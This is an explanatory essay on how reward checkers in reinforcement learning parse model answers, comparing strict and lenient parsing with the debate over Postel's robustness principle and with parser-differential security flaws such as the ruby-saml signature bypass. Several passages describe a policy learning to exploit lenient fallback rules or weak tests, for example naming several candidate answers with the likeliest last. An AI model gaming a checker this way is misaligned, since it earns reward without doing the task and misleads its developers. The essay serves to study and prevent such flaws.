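# Strict and lenient parsing in reward checkers, and the critique of Postel's robustness principle

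## How a checker turns a response into a reward

A reward checker is a program that reads a language model's response during training and decides whether to reward it. Developers use checkers where a machine can test an answer, mostly in mathematics and programming. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. Reinforcement learning here means that the model makes many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer used to be a second model trained to predict human preferences, but *Tulu 3* replaced it with a program. Papers also call the program a verifier, a grader or a scorer, and the model under training the policy.

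Checking an answer is easy when the response has the expected format. If a teacher asks for the final answer in a box and a student underlines it instead, the teacher can still read the underlined number. A checker can only apply preset rules to find an answer in a string of characters, so whoever writes the rules has to decide beforehand what the checker does when it finds no answer.

### The training loop

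*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps. At each step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses in total. Rules scored each response, and an algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters to make the better-scored responses more probable. Over the run, the policy's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The rules scored about 5.3 million responses, far too many for people to read, so whatever a checker does with an oddly formatted response may happen thousands of times without anyone seeing it.

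The update does not use the raw reward. It uses each response's standing within its group, the group being all the responses to one question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero when all the rewards are equal. The result, $A_i$, is the group-relative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it without $\epsilon$. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, includes $\epsilon$ and averages the squared deviations over the whole group when computing $\sigma$.

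In this example, a checker scores four responses to one question. A is right and follows the required format. B is right but gives its answer in an ordinary sentence. C and D are wrong. The advantages depend on how the checker scores B.

| Response | Reward if the checker insists on the format | Advantage | Reward if the checker also accepts the sentence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, in format | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
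| B: right, out of format | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C: wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D: wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

If the checker requires the format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A's normalized reward is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. If it also accepts B's sentence, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Training therefore makes the same text from B less likely under the strict checker and more likely under the lenient one.

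When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group earns the reward, the formula gives each rewarded response an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each unrewarded one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one response in sixteen is rewarded, its advantage is 3.87 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The rarer the reward, the larger the advantage of a rewarded response, whether or not it deserved the reward.

At the other extreme, when every response in a group earns the same reward, each has an advantage of zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that such groups contribute nothing to the update and are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. An overly strict checker creates more of them. If it rejects all sixteen responses because of their formatting, the policy learns nothing from the question, even if half of them had the right number.

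In the basic form of the method, which *DeepSeekMath* calls outcome supervision, every token of a response (a word or piece of a word) receives the response's advantage, so training has no separate signal for a right number in the wrong layout. When the checker requires the format, the update pushes down the probability of every token in B, including the correct arithmetic. It also pushes up the probability of every token in A, and since A and B differ mainly in layout, the policy can learn the layout from the contrast.

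### Three steps inside a math checker

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of math checkers, describes them as programs that extract part of a response, normalise it, and compare it with the reference answer stored with the problem. XTuner, an open-source toolkit for training language models, includes a checker short enough to follow from end to end.

The problem is to find how many pages a printer prints in 50 minutes at 25 pages a minute. The reference answer is 1250. The response reads "50 × 25 = 1,250, so it prints 1,250 pages. #### 1,250". The four hash marks before the final number are a convention from GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems.

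1. Extraction picks out the part of the response that the checker will treat as the final answer. The XTuner code keeps the last 300 characters, searches them for four hash marks followed by a space and a number, and takes the last match. That gives "1,250".
2. Normalisation rewrites the extracted answer into a standard form. The code deletes commas and dollar signs, which leaves "1250".
3. Comparison sets the result against the reference answer. The code asks whether the two strings are identical, character for character. They are, and the response earns 1.

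The extraction and normalisation steps in this small program don't quite fit together. The normalisation step deletes dollar signs in case a policy writes a price as "#### $18". But the extraction step's search allows only a minus sign, digits, full stops and commas after the space, so a dollar sign there makes the search fail. Normalisation never runs, and the response gets 0.

Other checkers carry out the three steps differently. A math reward in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library extracts the answer from between a pair of tags. If the math-verify package is installed, the code tests whether the extracted answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. Otherwise, it strips the whitespace and compares the two as strings, so "0.5" and "1/2" count as different answers. The same response can therefore earn different rewards on two machines.

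A code checker has no reference answer to compare against, so it extracts a program from the response and runs it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the usual arrangement, in which a compiler and a set of prepared test cases are used to judge whether the program is correct. An incorrect program can still pass the tests. If the task is to return the larger of two numbers and the tests try only the pairs (1, 2) and (0, 5), a program that always returns the second number passes. The checker also has to parse the report from the test run, which it can do incorrectly.

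### Two kinds of error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a checker's errors by comparison with an ideal checker that always returns the correct reward. The true reward is the average reward the ideal checker would give, and it measures how well the policy does the task. Developers rarely have an ideal checker, because it would cost too much or because nobody knows how to build it, so they train against a cheaper substitute. A false positive occurs when the substitute rewards a wrong response, and a false negative when it fails to reward a right one. The printer problem has an example of each.

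| | Checker gives 1 | Checker gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Response is right | Correct reward: "#### 1,250" | False negative: "#### 1,250." with a full stop at the end |
| Response is wrong | False positive: "It prints 1200 pages, or perhaps 1250", read by a checker that takes the last number it finds | Correct refusal: "#### 1,200" |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that earn a reward, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses that earn none. Rule-based checkers tend to produce false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement on 500 competition problems in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) also reports that exact-match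 rules reject many valid answers and that model judges accept wrong ones. In their experiments, Egashira and colleagues found that false negatives mostly slowed learning, whereas false positives that the policy could learn to trigger stalled or ruined it.

All of this assumes that the designer has decided which responses are right. Gupta and Joshi give the case of a correct number reached through faulty reasoning. Rewarding it is correct if the designer wants only the number, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. Likewise, if the prompt asks for four hash marks and the response omits them, withholding the reward is a false negative only if the designer cares about the number alone. Xin judges each checker by the forms of answer it claims to handle, admits that listing those forms is a judgement call, and publishes the lists so that others can dispute them. Some disputes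 about strictness are probably about which responses should count as right, and even a perfect checker would not settle them.

### Parsers, grammars and regular expressions

A parser is a program that takes a string of characters and works out its structure, such as which characters make up a number and which make up a label. Web browsers parse pages, compilers parse source code, and a checker's extraction step parses responses, usually only roughly.

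A grammar is the set of rules a parser uses to decide which strings belong to a format and how their parts fit together. For the printer problem, a small grammar might have two rules. An answer line is four hash marks, a space and a number. A number is an optional minus sign, then one or more digits, then optionally a full stop with more digits after it. "#### 1250" belongs to the format. "#### 1250." does not, because no digits follow the full stop, and neither does "#### 1,250", because the rules don't allow commas. A designer who wants to allow commas has to add a rule for them, which makes the change visible to everyone.

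Most checkers use something quicker, a regular expression, which is a compact notation for a pattern of characters that a program can search for. The pattern in the XTuner checker is

`#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

The pattern matches four hash marks, a space, an optional minus sign, and then one or more characters, each a digit, a full stop or a comma. The full stop is included to allow decimals, but the pattern doesn't limit where it can appear, so it matches "1250." as well as "12.50", and also "1.2.3" and a bare row of commas. This causes the false negative in the table above, where the extracted string "1250." keeps its full stop through normalisation and then fails to match "1250".

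Regular expressions also handle nesting badly. The typesetting language LaTeX writes one half as `\frac{1}{2}`, and policies often put it inside a box, as `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`. A pattern that reads from the opening brace of the box to the next closing brace returns the incomplete `\frac{1`. Finding the right closing brace requires counting nested braces to any depth, which a parser with a grammar can do but a regular expression in the strict sense cannot.

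### Strict and lenient checkers

A strict checker rewards only responses in the declared format. A lenient checker tries further rules, called fallback rules, when the declared format is missing or malformed. The XTuner code includes both approaches. Its "strict" extraction requires the hash marks, which, according to a code comment, "also tests the formatting of the model". Its "flexible" extraction takes the last number in the text. The reward function uses the strict extraction.

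*Tulu 3* has a longer chain of fallbacks for scoring multiple-choice questions. The program first looks for the exact closing phrase that the prompt requested. If that is missing, it tries looser variants such as "answer is" followed by a letter, then the last letter in parentheses, and finally the last standalone capital letter. For competition mathematics, the recipe tries three ways to find the answer. It uses looser extraction because models often ignored the format even after seeing worked examples of it, and because doing so sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points.

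Ten points is a lot, but that figure comes from testing finished models. In a test, rejecting a right answer only understates what the model can do, whereas in training the reward changes the policy. The policy can learn a neglected format if the checker rewards it. It can also learn whatever a fallback rule rewards, such as naming several candidate answers and putting the most likely one last. *Tulu 3* nonetheless also used the looser extraction for competition mathematics in the training reward. *DeepSeek-R1* instead describes requiring the final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it reliably.

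Strict checking also has a drawback, which appears early in training. If a policy gets half its answers right but uses the declared format only one time in twenty, and the two are independent, each response has a 2.5% chance of a reward from a strict checker. In a group of sixteen, the chance that no response earns a reward is $0.975^{16}$, or about 67%. About two questions in three therefore contribute nothing to the update, although on average eight of the sixteen responses are right. A lenient checker that read them all correctly would almost never leave such a group without a signal.

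When a response departs from the expected format, the checker must either guess the intended answer or reject the response. Internet engineers faced a very similar choice when they wrote programs to read messages from other programs, and for a long time the standard answer was Jon Postel's robustness principle, the advice to be liberal in what you accept.

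## The robustness principle and the case against it

Jon Postel edited many of the Internet's early specifications, which engineers publish in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). His advice to be liberal addressed a practical problem. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers send each other, and many people write programs that follow the same protocol, usually without seeing one another's code. If two of them read an unclear sentence in the specification differently, their programs can't communicate, even though both people have followed the specification as far as they can tell.

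Engineers can sometimes fix incompatibilities between their systems by meeting. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (Allman, 2011) describes the first InterOp, where companies tested their versions of a network file-sharing protocol with one another. Until then they had tested mostly against their own systems. The engineers spent eleven days together and argued through the nights over ambiguities in the specification. By the end, most of the systems worked with every other one, and the standard had improved. But no meeting can include everyone who will ever write a program for the Internet, so it helped that programmers could follow Postel's rule on their own.

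### From RFC 760 to RFC 1122

Postel gave the advice in *DoD standard Internet Protocol* (January 1980), or RFC 760, which specifies how computers send each other datagrams, the small packets that data travels in. He wrote that he had tried to be explicit but that there was still "the possibility of differing interpretations". An implementation (a program that carries out the specification) should therefore send only well-formed datagrams, but "accept any datagram that it can interpret". For example, it should "not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear".

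In this first version, receivers should be lenient because the specification may be unclear, but only when they can tell what a message means.

Both are missing from the version that became famous. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) uses datagrams to deliver a continuous stream of data reliably and in order. Its specification, *DoD standard Transmission Control Protocol* (1980), contains a single sentence on robustness, and *Transmission Control Protocol* (1981), or RFC 793, repeats it: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." The only change is that implementations "should" follow the principle in the 1980 version and "will" follow it in the 1981 version. The Internet Protocol's text also became firmer, from "should be conservative" in RFC 760 to "must be conservative" in RFC 791.

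*RFC 1122* (1989), a list of requirements for any computer connected to the Internet, extended the advice to every layer of the protocols. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards. *RFC 1122* puts the liberal half first: "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". It also says that "Software should be written to deal with every conceivable error, no matter how unlikely", because sooner or later a packet will arrive with that error. It advises programmers to assume that the network is full of malevolent senders trying to do as much damage as possible.

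A program can "deal with" a hostile packet by recognising it and throwing it away, without accepting it. RFC 1122 gives quite a mild example. If a specification defines four error codes and a fifth one arrives, the program may log it but must not fail. Under the conservative half of the principle, programmers should obey the specification and also avoid legal but obscure features, because the programs at the other end may handle them badly.

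Two less famous passages near the robustness principle in RFC 1122 bear directly on the later dispute. One recommends logging strange messages so that people can find the faulty programs that sent them. The other acknowledges that administrators often have to misconfigure correct systems to work with faulty ones, but insists that the default settings follow the official protocol, even though some vendors preferred to ship more accommodating ones. It predicts that the problem will shrink on its own as people retire the faulty systems.

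### Allman's middle ground

Eric Allman wrote Sendmail, a widely used program for delivering email, so he had long experience of badly formed messages. His article uses an invented protocol to show how the principle can help and how it can do harm. The protocol's messages contain a field, Y, which the specification reserves for future use and tells senders to set to zero. A conservative sender does so, and a liberal receiver doesn't check.

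When version 3 of the protocol gives the field Y a meaning, old receivers ignore the field and keep working. If they all required it to be zero, they would reject the new messages, and version 3 would be nearly impossible to introduce.

Suppose a careless programmer never sets Y, so it holds whatever was left in the computer's memory. No receiver checks the field, so nobody notices, and the program spreads. The mistake surfaces only when version 3 receivers start treating the leftover data as meaningful. By then there may be so many faulty programs that the designers can't use the field at all, even though leaving it unchecked is what makes the extension possible. Allman mentions that some implementations include a testing module that is strict about what it accepts, to find such mistakes early.

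He decides case by case how strict a program should be. The specification for email requires programs to handle lines of up to 998 characters, and he thinks accepting longer ones is probably fine. He thinks a program that reads the certificates used for digital signatures should be much stricter. Certificates usually use an encoding with only 65 permitted characters, so any other character could be a sign of an attack. A liberal program might skip the stray character, but he would reject the certificate.

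Sendmail, his own program, was a harder case. When the sender's address in an email had no domain name (the part after the @ sign), Sendmail added the local one. This worked in most companies but not for providers that host many organisations on one system, and it gave developers little reason to fix faulty mail programs. Some critics thought Sendmail should have accepted the incomplete address but left it unchanged. The word "liberal" in Postel's principle covers both accepting a message and repairing it, which are separate decisions.

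Allman concludes that programmers should apply the principle in moderation. He argues that the Internet was cooperative when Postel wrote the principle and has since become hostile. His examples are convincing individually, but they don't establish a general rule, so a programmer would have to judge a new case from scratch.

### Definite instead of liberal

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, agree with many of Allman's examples but think that programmers need a more definite line. They work on language-theoretic security, which applies the theory of formal languages to the handling of untrusted input. They offered their correction as a patch, the form in which programmers exchange changes to code, with a minus sign before a deleted line and a plus sign before its replacement. *The Postel Principle Patch* begins:

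```
- Be liberal about what you accept.
+ Be definite about what you accept.
```

Being definite means deciding exactly which inputs a program accepts and what each one means. Those inputs and their meanings make up the program's input language. Sassaman and colleagues want programmers to write this language down as a grammar and generate the parser from it. They argue that the usual practice of scattering small checks through the code rarely tests the input fully. One of their examples is using a regular expression to match nested structures, the same mistake that cuts a LaTeX fraction short.

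Under the patch, programmers should also treat the computing power needed to read input as a privilege and reduce it whenever possible. Security engineers already limit which files a program may open, because an attacker who takes over the program gains whatever access it has. Sassaman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to parsing, since a carefully built message can make a more powerful parser do more computation. Some formats need only a parser with a small, fixed memory, while others need one that can keep track of nesting to any depth. Others need a much more powerful parser because whether one part is valid depends on other parts far away. For the most complex formats, no program can correctly sort valid inputs from invalid ones in every case, and no amount of testing will change that.

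They advise using formats whose syntax needs nothing more complex than nesting, and avoiding length fields, which give the size of the part that follows. If a length field is damaged, the parser starts reading the next part in the wrong place and may misread the rest of the message before any later check can reject it.

A second argument concerns the limit in Postel's original wording, that the meaning must still be clear. Sassaman and colleagues point out that nobody can judge this from a single message, because a programmer has to know what other messages are possible to know what it might be confused with. Clarity therefore depends on the whole protocol. The same problem arises outside networking with the string "1,250". If everyone who writes to the program uses commas to group thousands, it means 1250. If some use a comma as the decimal mark, as many Europeans do, it could also mean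 1.25, and the string itself doesn't show which.

The undecidability argument matters only for very complex formats, not for a line containing one number. The argument about clarity also applies to simple formats, so it is probably more useful to anyone writing a reward checker.

They cite early programs for version 4 of the Internet Protocol as evidence from practice. These programs were liberal in what they accepted, and attackers exploited their weak parsing. Engineers responded by removing many options from normal use, and later systems came to treat packets that used those options as suspicious. The early leniency therefore led to a network that accepted less than its specification allowed.

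Allman blames the trouble on a more hostile Internet. Sassaman and colleagues answer that RFC 1122 already assumed hostile senders in 1989, and that the formats have since become more complex. If they are right, a programmer can find a sensible middle way only where the format is simple.

They also call the patch a stricter reading of Postel rather than a rejection of him. The fifth error code easily passes their test, because an error code has a fixed length and an unknown value doesn't change how a program reads the rest of the message.

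### How a tolerated error becomes permanent

Another criticism applies even without attackers. In a draft titled *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, Thomson (2017) advised against following Postel's principle at all. The draft's file name contained the words "postel-was-wrong". The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical design of the Internet, published the finished version as RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023).

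The later text is more careful. It separates protection against software defects and attacks, which its authors still consider necessary, from tolerance of input that the specification doesn't provide for. Tolerating such input, they write, "is no longer considered best practice in all scenarios". Even so, the board approved the text broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted the guidance applied as widely as the authors thought.

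The case against the robustness principle concerns its effects over many years. A programmer releases a program with a small error in the messages it sends. Receivers tolerate the error, so the program works and people install it. Any new receiver must then tolerate the error too, or its users will complain that it doesn't work with a popular program. Once enough receivers do this, the error is effectively part of the protocol, although it isn't in the specification. Engineers call a receiver that accommodates such errors "bug-for-bug compatible".

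Thomson and Schinazi conclude that a protocol tends to settle in one of two states. If most programs are strict, a new program with an error fails at once, and its author has to fix it before anyone will use it. If most programs are tolerant, the faulty program works, and every later program has to tolerate the same error. Both states are stable because each new programmer has to work with what is already installed, whatever the specification says.

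Their main example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A client begins with a message that can carry a list of extensions, in any order. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last extension in the list was empty, so client developers had to make sure the last one was never empty.

The example is slightly awkward because the faulty servers were too strict and refused messages that the specification allowed. Still, the way the fault became permanent fits the argument. Client developers worked around it, so the servers' owners had no reason to fix it.

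The remedy is to maintain the protocol. When someone finds an error or a gap, the people responsible should correct the program or the specification, and receivers should fail visibly on input that the specification doesn't cover. Thomson and Schinazi call this "virtuous intolerance" and attach several conditions to it. Strict receivers must be common enough that anyone writing a new program will run into one. The error must reach someone who can fix it, preferably with a message explaining what went wrong. People must also be able to update the software, which they can't do on some devices. Thomson's 2017 draft also requires fatal errors to be rare, since people who see them constantly will ignore them or work around them.

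A strict reward checker meets only some of these conditions. It checks every response, and training updates the policy at every step. But a reward of 0 comes with no explanation, and formatting errors can be common early in training.

The two authors are somewhat inconsistent about when leniency does the most harm. They write that the principle best suits the early phases of a system, because people learn more from deploying an imperfect protocol than from perfecting it on paper. They also write that tolerance is particularly harmful in early implementations, because their quirks affect every later one. Both can be true, since the benefit comes immediately and the harm comes later. But a programmer who starts out lenient needs a plan for when to stop, and the published text gives only general advice about planning to remove workarounds.

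### In Postel's defence

One defence of the principle is that its critics misread Postel. In an email archived by the Unix Heritage Society, a correspondent who signs himself John writes that people who knew Postel told him Postel wanted programs to be liberal where the specification is ambiguous, not to accept input that is simply wrong. On this view, a program should be prepared for invalid input so that it can reject it. John even thinks that Sassaman and colleagues are among the few who understand the principle properly.

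This testimony is second-hand, but the texts support much of it. Postel's reason in RFC 760 was that readers might interpret the specification differently, and Thomson, who disagrees with his conclusion, praises him for admitting it. But the defence goes a little too far. A datagram with a "technical error" is malformed even when its meaning is clear, and Postel wanted programs to accept it. He seems to have wanted programs to tolerate some malformed input as well as ambiguity, but not to accept garbage.

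The limit was also easy to miss for a programmer who knew only the sentence in RFC 793, which doesn't mention clear meaning. Even Sassaman and colleagues, who rely on the longer passage, credit it to the 1980 TCP specification, which has only the short sentence. The wording they quote comes from the Internet Protocol specification.

The other defence is that refusing a message can harm someone who did nothing wrong and can't fix the problem. Allman, for example, complains about websites that reject any email address containing a plus sign, although such addresses are legal.

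A more serious case comes from Internet routing, where networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which routes they can offer. A router often copies parts of an announcement from one neighbour to the next without checking them. The 2006 specification required a router that received an invalid announcement to reset its session with the neighbour that sent it. That neighbour might only have passed on somebody else's mistake, and a reset also disrupts the valid routes they share. According to Thomson and Schinazi, most implementers didn't follow the rule. In many networks, routers treated the affected route as withdrawn and kept the session open.

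So the strict rule failed here much as lenient ones do. The routers' behavior drifted from the specification because following it caused too many problems. Thomson and Schinazi also accept that strictness is dangerous in general, warning that shutting out faulty programs can split a protocol and do more harm than the errors would have.

### Giving errors a meaning

In 2015, a new BGP specification set out precise rules for each kind of error, including the action a router must take. These rules were less strict than the old ones, but they didn't leave each programmer to decide how to handle a malformed message.

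The web has the best-known example of this approach, and also of its opposite. HTML is the language of web pages, and XML is a general-purpose format for documents and data. Both mark up text with tags in angle brackets, such as `<b>` and `</b>` around bold text in HTML. In the following line, the writer has closed the tags in the wrong order:

`<b>one <i>two</b> three</i>`

The bold section ends in the middle of the italic one. The XML specification treats this as a fatal error. The parser must report it and must not continue passing the document to the application normally. The writer finds out as soon as they test the page, but if they don't test it, the reader gets an error in place of the text.

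The HTML standard also treats the line as an error, but it defines the result. The parser closes the italics together with the bold and then opens the italics again, so "one" comes out bold, "two" bold and italic, and "three" italic. Every browser that follows the standard styles the three words the same way.

This differs from the leniency that worried Allman. He complained that browsers accepted pages with missing closing tags, which left it unclear where each tag belonged, and that the faulty form had become so common that it was a de facto standard. His article also recommends an essay by Tim Bray, an editor of the XML specification, against applying Postel's principle to XML. Once a standard fixes where a missing tag goes, browsers no longer have to guess. Thomson exempted HTML from his criticism in 2017 for this reason, provided that the specification clearly states the proper reaction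 to each input.

Thomson recounts that the original specification of JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, omitted important details, including what to do when an object contains the same name twice. One parser might keep the first value and another the last, a disagreement that security researchers call a parser differential. A revised specification couldn't undo the differences, so it described the part of the format that programs handled the same way. A stricter variant, I-JSON, banned the troublesome cases, but few parsers adopted it, because it would have made them reject some valid JSON. Many instead follow an algorithm from the JavaScript specification, which defines exactly how to handle such inputs rather than banning them.

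Defining how a parser should handle errors has drawbacks. Thomson and Schinazi note that a flexible format is harder to specify and implement, and that people get its rarely used variations wrong. They think flexibility is most justified when people write the input by hand, as with web pages. Sassaman and colleagues' argument implies that the rules for errors are also part of the input language, so they count towards the computing power that a parser needs.

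### Where they agree and where they part

All sides agree that programs should be careful about what they send, and that an unexpected message should not crash a program or let an attacker control it. They also accept extensions, as long as the specification makes clear how a program should treat something new.

These writers disagree about what a program should do with a malformed message whose meaning seems obvious. In 1980, Postel would have accepted it. Allman would first ask what could go wrong, and would be much stricter with a certificate than with an email containing an overlong line. Sassaman and colleagues would accept it only if the grammar includes it and the format is simple enough to parse safely. Thomson and Schinazi would rather reject it unless the specification covers it, and then get the faulty program or the specification corrected.

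Whether a receiver should tolerate malformed messages depends largely on whether anyone can correct the sender. Tolerance is sensible when nobody can, because refusing the messages only hurts the people who depend on them. Otherwise, tolerance removes the reason to fix the sender. Thomson and Schinazi say their advice applies only where people can update the software.

In reinforcement learning the sender is the policy, and the purpose of training is to change it. This makes the case for strictness stronger than it is in most Internet settings. It also weakens the comparison with HTML. Writers gain nothing from badly ordered tags, so a standard that defines how to parse them doesn't lead to more of them. A checker's fallback rule can be just as exact, but a policy gains by writing whatever the rule rewards, so the designer also has to consider what the policy would learn to write.

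## How two programs come to read one input differently

A message on the Internet usually passes through several programs, and one of them often makes a decision that another relies on. For example, a company's filter may inspect a request and pass it to a server, which carries it out. If the two programs read the request differently, the server may do something the filter did not approve. Liberal parsing makes this more likely, because programmers who accept malformed input have to choose a meaning for it, and two programmers may choose differently.

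### What counts as a parser differential

Let $P$ and $Q$ be two parsers, and write $P(x)$ for the result that $P$ returns for an input $x$. The two have a parser differential if there is an input $x$ that both accept, with

$$P(x) \neq Q(x)$$

Some programs read the string "010" as 8 because they take a leading zero to mean that the number is in base 8. Others ignore the zero and read it as 10.

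A wider definition adds the inputs that only one of the two programs accepts. The same formula covers them if $\bot$ stands for a refusal. In JavaScript, for example, `parseInt` turns "25x" into 25, while `Number` returns "not a number" for the same string. The wider definition is more useful for reward checkers, where the policy loses its reward if the checker refuses the input.

Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, first define a parser differential as two parsers for the same format building different parse trees from one valid input. A parse tree records how the parts of an input fit together. After going through eighteen examples, they conclude that this definition is too narrow. Often the input is invalid and both parsers wrongly accept it. In other cases the programmers had different formats in mind from the start. Each program may also look free of bugs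 when someone examines it alone, which is partly why these faults are hard to find.

*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, distinguishes parser differentials from what they call insufficient recognition, where a program's checks on its input don't establish what the rest of the program assumes. Unlike a differential, which needs two parsers, this fault can occur in a single program.

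### Common causes

Repeated fields are a frequent cause. A web address can carry named values after a question mark, and the same name can appear twice, as in `?foo=1&foo=123`. Ali and Smith report that the web package of the Go language returns the first value, 1, while Django, a framework for building websites in Python, returns the last, 123. Both behaviours are deliberate and documented, but a system that uses both will read the same address in two ways.

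Android phones had a more serious version of this problem. An Android app is a ZIP archive, and the ZIP format allows two files with the same name without specifying which one counts. The parser that verified an app's signature picked one file, and the parser that installed the app picked the other. The difference seems to have been unintentional. One parser stored the files in a table where a later entry replaces an earlier one, and the other used a table that returned the earlier entry.

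Programs also differ in what they ignore. `parseInt` stops at the "x" in "25x", so the text after the "x" can change without changing the result. *Blind Spots* (2023) uses the term "blind spots" for parts of an input that can take any value without affecting a program's output. A blind spot is harmless while every program ignores the same text, but if another program reads that text, one document can look completely different in two viewers.

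Truncation happens when two programs disagree about where the input ends. Some programming languages mark the end of a string with a character whose value is zero. Others store the string's length separately and treat the zero character like any other. If a string consists of "42", a zero character and "7", a program written in the first kind of language reads "42" and ignores the rest.

Silent repair is the cause closest to Postel's advice. XML comments go between `<!--` and `-->`, and programs ignore their contents. In 2020 a researcher found that several XML parsers on Apple's phones accepted the invalid comment `<!--->`. One parser treated it as the start of a comment and skipped the text that followed, while another treated it as a complete comment and read on. The phones store apps' permissions in XML, so the parsers could disagree about what an app was allowed to do.

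Normalisation, which converts input to a standard form, can have the same effect on valid input. In a web address, a path such as `/a;b/c` may contain a parameter after the semicolon. In a case from 2020, the server that decided which requests to forward kept the parameter as part of the path, and the server behind it deleted the parameter, leaving `/a/c`. Both servers had normalised the address, but to different standard forms.

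### Certificates with two readers

When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the website presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its encryption key. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose, issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The authority reads the name once, and browsers read it again on every visit. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) investigated whether the authority and the browsers read the same name.

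They found that a certificate could contain several names and that programs chose among them differently. Suppose the names are shop.example, bank.example and an asterisk, which stands for any name. An authority using the most convenient function in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, would read only the first name, shop.example, which the applicant owns. Internet Explorer accepted every name in the list except such a broad asterisk, so it would also accept the certificate for bank.example. Firefox read only the last name, the asterisk, so it would accept the certificate for every site on the web.

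Kaminsky and colleagues think Internet Explorer was probably right to accept every name in a certificate, since they knew of no rule limiting a certificate to one. OpenSSL could also return all the names, and its documentation showed how. But in the open-source programs the researchers looked at, programmers had used the shorter code that returns only the first.

Truncation caused a similar problem. If a name consisted of "bank.example", a zero character and ".shop.example", the certificate authority read the whole name and asked the owner of shop.example for approval. Internet Explorer and Firefox followed a different convention for where a string ends, so they stopped at the zero character and read "bank.example".

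For both faults, the paper's summary of remedies lists the makers of cryptographic libraries as having to act, and browser makers and certificate authorities only as "possibly" having to. That seems sensible, because there were far fewer libraries to correct than authorities. An authority could hide the differences between browsers by refusing requests with several names or a zero character, but there were over 200 authorities by some counts, and a browser that trusted all of them was only as safe as the least careful one.

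### Two parsers for one signed message

The second case involves single sign-on, which lets people log in once, for example with their employer, and then use other sites without another password. In SAML, a single sign-on standard, the employer's system sends the site an XML message that names the user. The message travels through the user's own browser, so the site needs a signature to detect tampering.

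The signature covers the user's name only indirectly. The message contains an assertion, which names the user, and a signed block, which contains a digest of the assertion. The digest is a short string computed from the assertion. The site computes this digest itself, compares it with the one in the message, and verifies the signature on the block. As long as the digest it compares against comes from the block it verifies, nobody can change the name without making one of the checks fail.

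GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, by one of the people who found the flaw, explains what went wrong in ruby-saml, a Ruby library that handles SAML messages. The library used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, and each check combined data from both.

| Check | Found by Nokogiri | Found by REXML |
|---|---|---|
| Does the assertion match the digest? | The assertion | The digest |
| Is the signature valid? | The signed block | The signature |

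According to OSV's public record of the vulnerability, *CVE-2025-25291*, the two parsers can build entirely different document structures from the same XML. For certain messages, they found different signature sections. The first check passed because the digest from REXML matched the assertion, and the second passed because the signature from REXML was valid for the block from Nokogiri. But that block didn't contain the digest, so the signature didn't protect the assertion. Anyone with one validly signed message from an organisation could log in as any of its users.

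The maintainer considered removing one of the parsers, but this would have broken programs that depended on the library. Fixing one disagreement at a time didn't work either. The first report arrived on 4 November 2024, and eight days later a second researcher found another disagreement between the parsers that defeated the planned fix. The corrected version, released on 12 March 2025, still contained both parsers. According to GitHub, the more fundamental fault was that the two checks weren't connected. The library had already extracted the signed block, and if it had taken the digest from there, it would have been secure even with two parsers.

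Nokogiri had also detected errors in some of the malformed messages. It recorded them in a list and continued parsing, so a programmer had to know to check the list. GitHub estimates that checking it would have stopped at least one of the attacks, though it considers this far from a complete fix.

### When agreement can be proved

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, describe these problems in general terms. A sender encodes a message $M$ as $E(M)$, and a receiver decodes it as $D(E(M))$. Trouble becomes possible whenever

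$$D(E(M)) \neq M$$

They recommend giving two programs the same input and comparing the parse trees, a method that had helped to uncover the certificate flaws. This test can find differences but can't show that there are none. Showing that requires a proof that the parsers are equivalent, and the report makes such equivalence a requirement for building secure systems from several components.

In formal language theory, a language is the set of strings that a grammar accepts. A question is decidable if some procedure always finishes with the correct answer. Whether two grammars accept exactly the same strings is decidable only for simple types of grammar.

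| Type of format | What a parser needs | Example | Is there a general procedure for comparing two grammars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount of memory | Four hash marks, a space and a number | Yes |
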